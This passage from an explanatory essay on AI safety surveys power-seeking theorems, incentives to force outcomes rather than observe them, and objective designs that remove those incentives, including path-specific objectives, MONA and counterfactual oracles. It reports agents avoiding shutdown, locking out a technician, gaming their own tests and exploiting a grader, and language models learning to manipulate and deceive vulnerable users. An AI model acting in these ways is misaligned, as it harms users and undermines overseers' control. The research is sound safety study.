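Suppose the rewards for an open valve and for a shut valve are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent averages 1/2 if the timer sets the position each night, and also if the valve is welded shut. If the agent has a handle and can choose the position every day, it picks the better one and averages 2/3. Welding removes all the uncertainty without adding any power, and an agent that gives up the handle for a weld loses power. The agent with the handle can also have certainty by deciding what it will do.

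In other cases, predictability and power go together. Rhinehart and colleagues took inspiration from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that opens and closes a door between two chambers of gas until all the molecules are on one side. The gas is then more orderly and can do work, such as pushing a piston. The researchers expect agents that make their surroundings orderly to gain abilities in a similar way, but describe the connection as informal.

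An agent can also want control when nothing is uncertain. Suppose it has ten moves in which to change a number, and each move shifts the number by 0.01. If it uses the first move to improve its tools instead, each of the other nine will shift the number by 0.1. The agent wants the number to be either as high or as low as possible, but we don't know which. If we compare any plan that uses only small moves in one direction with any plan that uses the improved tools to push in one direction, each is equally likely to be the better of the two, as we would expect from Gallow's result for two acts. Yet the best plan always begins with improving the tools. This is a simplified version of an objection that a reader raised to Gallow's draft, and it succeeds against any attempt to infer the agent's first move from comparisons between pairs of complete plans. The objection relies on similar outcomes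 having similar values, which Gallow's independence assumption rules out.

### Is power useful for most goals?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) addresses the question with weaker assumptions about random goals. These assumptions favour no outcome in advance and allow any assignment of values except indifference between all outcomes. Tarsney compares positions by the *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent could bring about from them, and considers four definitions of power.

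| A position gives more power than another if it offers | How often an agent with random goals chooses it over the other |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some besides | More than half the time |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift each one slightly in any direction | Almost always |
| Every lottery the other offers, and some besides, once we relabel the outcomes | At least half the time |
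| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift each one, once we relabel the outcomes | More than half the time |

Gallow had called a similar claim uninteresting because any free ability is useful, including the ability to dance the Macarena. Tarsney replies that the results also imply that an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Both observing and forcing can increase power in this sense. As in Good's theorem, an agent can always ignore a free reading, so the reading never removes a lottery and may add some. An agent that seeks power therefore needn't prefer forcing to observing.

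Real choices usually involve tradeoffs, and then the definitions may not rank the options. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could predict what agents with random goals tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. From one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. From another, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. If three outcomes are worth 1 to the agent and one is worth 0, the first position has an expected value of 1 and the second 5/6. If one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0, the first has an expected value of 1/3 and the second 1/2. Which position counts as more powerful therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent values.

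The exception is an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would want to be in that position, unless it expects to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to reach it. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument for power-seeking is much more informative about an agent with a good chance of such dominance than about one with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet life.

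A person can have complete power without reducing anyone else's. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and they are so deferential that any one of them can get any topping just by suggesting it. Their power conflicts only when they want different things and stop deferring.

An agent's patience also affects how it can gain power. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an agent that cares only about the next step gains the most power by moving to a state with many immediate successors, at least when the results of its actions are certain. An agent that doesn't discount the future can't gain power by moving, because it could already reach anything it could reach after the move.

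### From wanting power to taking it from people

Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent does at least as well by keeping more options open, and so by avoiding being switched off. They conjectured that very patient agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that this conjecture needs a separate defence. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, and an agent that pursues some power may not pursue enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad has uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare also matters.

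The same point applies to the technician. Locking the technician out left the agent 5 better off, the difference between 50 and 45. An agent that valued the technician's freedom at more than 5 would keep reading the sensor.

Thorstad also questions what we can learn by counting reward functions. Suppose designers replace an agent's switched-off state with a large network of harmless states in which it can only count sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this is an easy way to make agents safe, or a sensible agent would treat all those states alike, in which case counting states reveals little about what it will do. The second seems far more plausible, which is a problem for any argument that relies on the number of options.

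A further objection is that training doesn't draw goals at random. An agent that values helping an old lady across the street might not easily have valued robbing her, even though swapping the two values gives another possible set of goals. Thorstad (2024) similarly argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that a theorem that assumes nothing about designers can show what might happen if they used no judgement, but not what will happen when they use some, which is what we want to know.

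These objections are strong against arguments that start from not knowing an agent's goals. They are weaker against the warning from Rhinehart and colleagues, which concerns a goal that designers chose and trained the agent to pursue. In that case, the open practical questions are what else the agent values, what it can affect, and what trade-offs its influence would involve.

### When aversion to uncertainty leads to control

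An agent that dislikes uncertainty can respond in several ways besides taking control. The table shows when each response is likely. Control requires all the conditions to hold at once.

| Response | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Control | The agent benefits from predictable states and not just predictable observations. Variation would continue if it did nothing. It can influence the source, and the influence lasts. Over its horizon, this costs less than observing, and the attempt adds less uncertainty than it removes. Nothing else it values outweighs the gain. |
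| Hiding | The agent benefits from predictable observations. It can reach a place where little happens, and it wants nothing that lies elsewhere. |
| Self-restraint | The agent's own actions are the main source of variation, or it can't foresee their effects. |
| Cooperation | Other agents will share their plans or keep agreements, and this costs less than controlling them. |

The surprise-minimising agent showed self-restraint when it stood still in a maze where nothing else moved. A more capable agent of this kind could also limit changes to itself, since new abilities make its own later choices harder to foresee. It might turn down an upgrade that a power-seeking agent would accept.

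Cooperation can be the cheapest option. If the technician agrees to leave the weld alone for a single payment of 5, the patient agent spends 25 in total, compared with 45 for the weld and the lock. The agreement remains cheaper than the lock as long as the technician breaks it on fewer than about 2% of days. If the technician instead already reads the timer every night and will pass on the setting for 0.2 a day, the agent spends 10 over its horizon and has no reason to weld the valve.

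## Can an objective reward observing without rewarding forcing?

An agent has no reason to weld the valve as long as it can easily learn the timer's setting. A designer might prefer an objective that favours observing even when observing is harder than forcing. Such objectives exist for the valve, but most need a model of what would have happened if the agent had left things alone. They also remove only the reward for forcing, so the agent may still force an outcome by accident or for some other reason.

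Information gain is the obvious candidate because it gives no reward for welding. But, as with the kicked valve, it also rewards the agent each time it removes uncertainty that it created. An agent that knows the valve is shut can spin the wheel each night until both positions are equally likely, then gain 1 bit by reading the position. After a month it has gained 30 bits and is no surer of the valve's position than when it began. Unlike the infogain agents that watched moving particles, which relied on existing randomness, this agent creates its own. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same loop with a fair die, where an agent gains ln 6 nats, or 2.58 bits, from every throw. Belikov proposes testing whether limits on an agent's energy would make such loops unsustainable.

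Counting from before the agent acts would remove this reward, but it would bring back the 1 bit for welding an uncertain valve.

### Questions with fixed answers

One solution is to reward only information about something the agent can't change. When an answer is fixed, the gains from successive observations add up to the total reduction in uncertainty, as *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* notes for models that search for a hidden answer. An agent rewarded for information about last week's timer setting can therefore earn at most 1 bit, however often it reads the sensor, and it earns nothing by spinning the wheel.

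The fixed question can also be about how the world works. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a small grid with a source of random noise next to the agent's starting point. Two agents that sought unpredictable observations watched the noise and stopped exploring. A third agent, rewarded for information about which environment it was in, ignored the noise and explored normally.

The drawback is that an agent that already knows the rules has no reason to check today's valve. Some fixed questions also give the agent a reason to do damage. If the question is what pressure will burst the valve, bursting it may be the quickest way to find out.

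### What would have happened anyway

To keep the agent learning about the valve itself, the designer can reward information about X₀, the position the valve would have been in if the agent had only waited. If Y is what the agent sees after taking action a, the reward is I(X₀; Y | a). The table compares this reward with ordinary information gain when the timer's setting is unknown and both positions are equally likely.

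| Action | Ordinary information gain (bits) | Information about X₀ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the timer's setting | 1 | 1 |
| Weld the valve shut | 0 | 0 |
| Spin the wheel, then read the valve | 1 | 0 |
| Use the probe that knocks half of open valves shut | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Swap the timer's settings, then read the valve | 1 | 1 |

The agent is no longer rewarded for spinning the wheel, because the valve's new position reveals nothing about the timer. It is rewarded less than before for using the probe, because the probe itself may have caused a reading of "shut". The last row is less reassuring, because the agent is indifferent between leaving the timer alone and rewiring it, as long as it can work out the original setting.

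Nobody can observe X₀ once the agent has interfered, so the designer has to supply a model that connects X₀ to what the agent sees. If the model omits the fact that spinning the wheel moves the valve, a reading taken after a spin counts as a reading of X₀ and earns 1 bit, so the agent is again rewarded for randomising.

The designer must also choose when the baseline, meaning what would have happened anyway, starts. If it restarts each night, the agent can spin the timer's dial tonight for no reward. Tomorrow the random setting counts as part of the baseline, so reading it earns 1 bit, which gives an agent that plans two nights ahead a reason to spin the dial. This doesn't work if the baseline starts on the agent's first night. But then, after months of repairs, the agent is still rewarded for knowledge of the plant as it was before them.

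### Reading incentives from a diagram

*Agent Incentives* shows how to check for such problems without calculating any rewards. It uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. One variable is the agent's decision, and at least one is its utility. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent sees that variable before it decides.

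For the valve, draw arrows from the timer to the valve and from the valve to the payoff. Draw another from the decision to the payoff, because the agent chooses a plan, and one from the decision to the valve, because the agent can weld it. *Agent Incentives* proves three tests:

- The agent can have a reason to observe a variable that its decision doesn't affect if the variable could reveal more about the payoff than the decision and the agent's other observations already do.
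- The agent can benefit from control of a variable if a path of arrows runs from it to the payoff, once we have removed the arrows that represent useless observations.
- The agent can have a reason to influence a variable if a path runs from the decision through that variable to the payoff. This is an *instrumental control incentive*.

The timer passes the first test. A second gauge on the timer fails that test if the agent can already see the timer's setting. The valve passes the third test because a path runs from the decision through the valve to the payoff. If the agent has no welding equipment, the arrow from the decision to the valve disappears, and the valve fails the third test. It still passes the second because the agent would benefit from controlling it.

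A diagram passes a test exactly when some choice of numbers would create the incentive. The tests don't measure how strong an incentive is, so the diagram is the same whether forcing the valve is worth 5 or almost nothing. They also require the designer to know which variables affect which, and they work less well when those relationships change over time.

Rewarding information about X₀ removes the direct path from decision to valve to reward, because X₀ depends on the timer and not on the agent. But if the agent learns about the timer by looking at the valve, a longer path remains from decision to valve to reading to reward, so the agent has a reason to keep the valve informative. A sensor wired directly to the timer removes this path too.

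*Agent Incentives* applies the third test to a recommender whose posts influence a user's opinions, which in turn influence clicks. The paper proposes rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The recommender still has a reason to show posts the user would like, but it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. This works only if the model correctly predicts what the user would click if their opinions had not changed. Training it on people influenced by earlier posts could build that influence into the reward.

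### Leaving a causal route out of the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. The designer marks part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. The objective then scores each action as if the delicate part had followed the course it would have taken under a default action, while everything else responds to what the agent really does. If a is the action, ā the default and Z the delicate part, the agent maximises the expected value of

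U(a, Z_ā) instead of U(a, Z_a)

The objective also uses this imputed course to calculate later rewards, which prevents the two-night trick. When the agent considers spinning the dial tonight, the objective scores tomorrow as if the dial had not moved.

In the two-plan example, plan A yields 10 if the valve is open and plan B yields 4 if it is shut. An ordinary agent forces the valve open and gets 10. If the valve is delicate, forcing it open and following A scores only 5, because the timer would have opened it half the time. Reading the timer and choosing the matching plan scores 7, so the agent observes, and its owner gets 3 less on average than if it had forced the valve.

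That result assumes the designer can simulate the timer. Farquhar and colleagues offer two cruder ways to estimate how the delicate part changes over time. The table shows how each works for the valve if reading carries no penalty, welding carries a tiny one and the valve is shut tonight.

| Estimate of the valve's position | What the designer must know | What the agent does | Actual average payoff |
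|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary reward) | Nothing extra | Forces the valve open, follows A | 10 |
| Policy baseline: simulate what happens if the agent waits | How the timer controls the valve | Reads the timer, matches the plan to it | 7 |
| State baseline: a rule for how the valve usually behaves | That it is open on half of all days | Follows A | 5 |
| Fixed state: the valve stays as it is tonight | Tonight's position | Follows B | 2 |

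With the two cruder estimates, the timer's setting does not affect the agent's score, so the agent ignores the sensor. A poor baseline thus removes the reason to observe along with the reason to force. A good baseline may be hard to get. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone cannot establish these path-specific effects beyond a single step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

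In an example of the method, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It earns a reward of 1 by taking a long path and 10 by taking a short one, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. The ordinary agent does so and gets 10, while the path-specific agent takes the long path. The path-specific objective removes the incentive to push the person aside, but when the agent acts at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocks them into the river by accident and then takes the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43.

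It also gives the agent no reason to avoid side effects, even if following plan A shakes the pipe and tends to jam the valve. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. They think this is hard to prove.

### Incentives that training can reveal

A designer might instead leave the reward unchanged and use a learner that doesn't discover the benefits of forcing. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it were absent. The paper showed that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive, even when the performance measure stays the same.

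In the first test, a learner predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its penalty was the squared error. If it predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other lost all its variance on the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now but makes the next step easier to predict. In the second test, the learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned 0.5 more immediately but lowered the next step's reward by 1. The learner's objective counted only the present reward, so it should have defected.

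Ordinary training methods almost never revealed the incentive in either test, but *population-based training* often did. It trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that gives up some accuracy to make its future easier can therefore do well at the next comparison and be copied. Larger populations and shorter intervals between comparisons made this more common.

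Krueger and colleagues then tried two other methods on the prisoner's dilemma. An outer loop of reinforcement learning revealed the incentive when it added up rewards over more than one step. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move from past rewards, revealed it without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated on the previous move too, which made cooperation look better than it was.

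Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to another copy of the environment after every step. An agent that welded a valve tonight would work at a different plant tomorrow, and another agent would get the benefit. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and a comparison after every step. The method requires many copies of the environment that don't affect one another.

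It did not work in a simulation of a news recommender. The simulated users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and those who liked the recommendations used the service more. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%.

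Farquhar and colleagues later used this simulation to test path-specific objectives, treating users' interests as the delicate part. All three baselines reduced the drift in interests without meaningfully lowering accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Some drift remained because the simulated users always came to like what they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.

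These experiments used very small models, and the recommender had a single hidden layer. They show that the training method matters, but not how often current systems behave this way.

### Tests on language models

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models rewarded for positive feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Because the reward was for approval, this is evidence that models learn to steer users, but not that they prefer predictable ones. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) examines how a model can change which tasks people bring to it. A deployed model can therefore shift its own inputs, whether or not its training rewards it for doing so.

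In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a method that removes the reward for influencing later steps. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to write test cases for a programming problem and then write code, which they graded with those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests. Its code scored well on these but badly on separate, more thorough tests. This resembles forcing, since the model used its first step to make a good result on the second nearly certain.

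The method trains the model only on the reward for the current step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. The paper proves that a model trained this way has no control incentive over later states or rewards. In the experiment, this model got a lower measured score than the ordinary model but wrote better code.

An agent trained this way has a reason to weld the valve only if welding earns immediate reward or the overseer approves. The drawback is that it won't learn good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. The paper's example is the move that baffled expert Go players when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The method also depends on where the overseer's judgement comes from. When approval was based on the results a frozen model got by finishing the task, the agent learned to exploit the frozen model and multi-step cheating returned.

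### Forecasters without a reward for steering

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a *counterfactual oracle*, which makes forecasts but gains no reward from their influence on people. The system occasionally erases an answer before anyone reads it, and scores the oracle only on those occasions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two copies of the world and finds that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

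The drawback is that the answers can be wrong when people do read them. In one experiment, an oracle predicted the profits of fictional companies, and publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. If the original profit would have been 100, the oracle correctly predicts 100 for the case in which nobody reads the answer, but publishing that prediction raises the profit to 130. Only a prediction of 175 would come true if published.

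Erasing answers also leaves some questions unanswered. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids this by erasing answers only inside the oracle's planning model. However, Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that any answer of this kind describes the wrong world, because the person who asked will read it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that other predictors may anticipate the hidden answer, and sees no clean way to ignore all such loops.

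Another option is to forecast the outcome separately for each action that people might take in response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases exceeds 1/2. If distancing always prevents the outbreak and its absence always allows one, no single forecast can be right. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is right whatever the government does. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the choice of action. Even then, people can check only the forecast for the action they take.

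In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor that learns from a fixed set of data. Its training doesn't reward or select it for the effects of its forecasts, but it can still predict what would follow from publishing each possible forecast. If several forecasts would come true once published, a separate program chooses among them using explicit rules that people can audit. Their safety argument depends on assumptions about training, and they specify requirements for the part that prepares the data but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

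The choice between forecasts matters because a predictor can settle on a self-confirming one without being rewarded for steering, as the video platform did when it retrained to a performatively stable forecast. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also see the answer, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. With Heitzig's figures for how people react, a predictor that starts at 40% and corrects itself after each announcement moves to 31%, then 23%, and eventually settles at 10%. That forecast is accurate, but it has helped to make the company likely to fail. As with the platform's two stable forecasts, accuracy gives no reason to prefer 10% to 90%.

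Heitzig would have the oracle report a range, chosen by a fixed rule, so that it has no choice to make. In the simplest version of the rule, the range covers everything that could happen if people acted on any part of the answer. For the start-up, a version that also includes all three self-confirming forecasts gives a range of 10% to 90%. The investors learn very little from this range, and if they hear it, the company's chance of success is about 41%.
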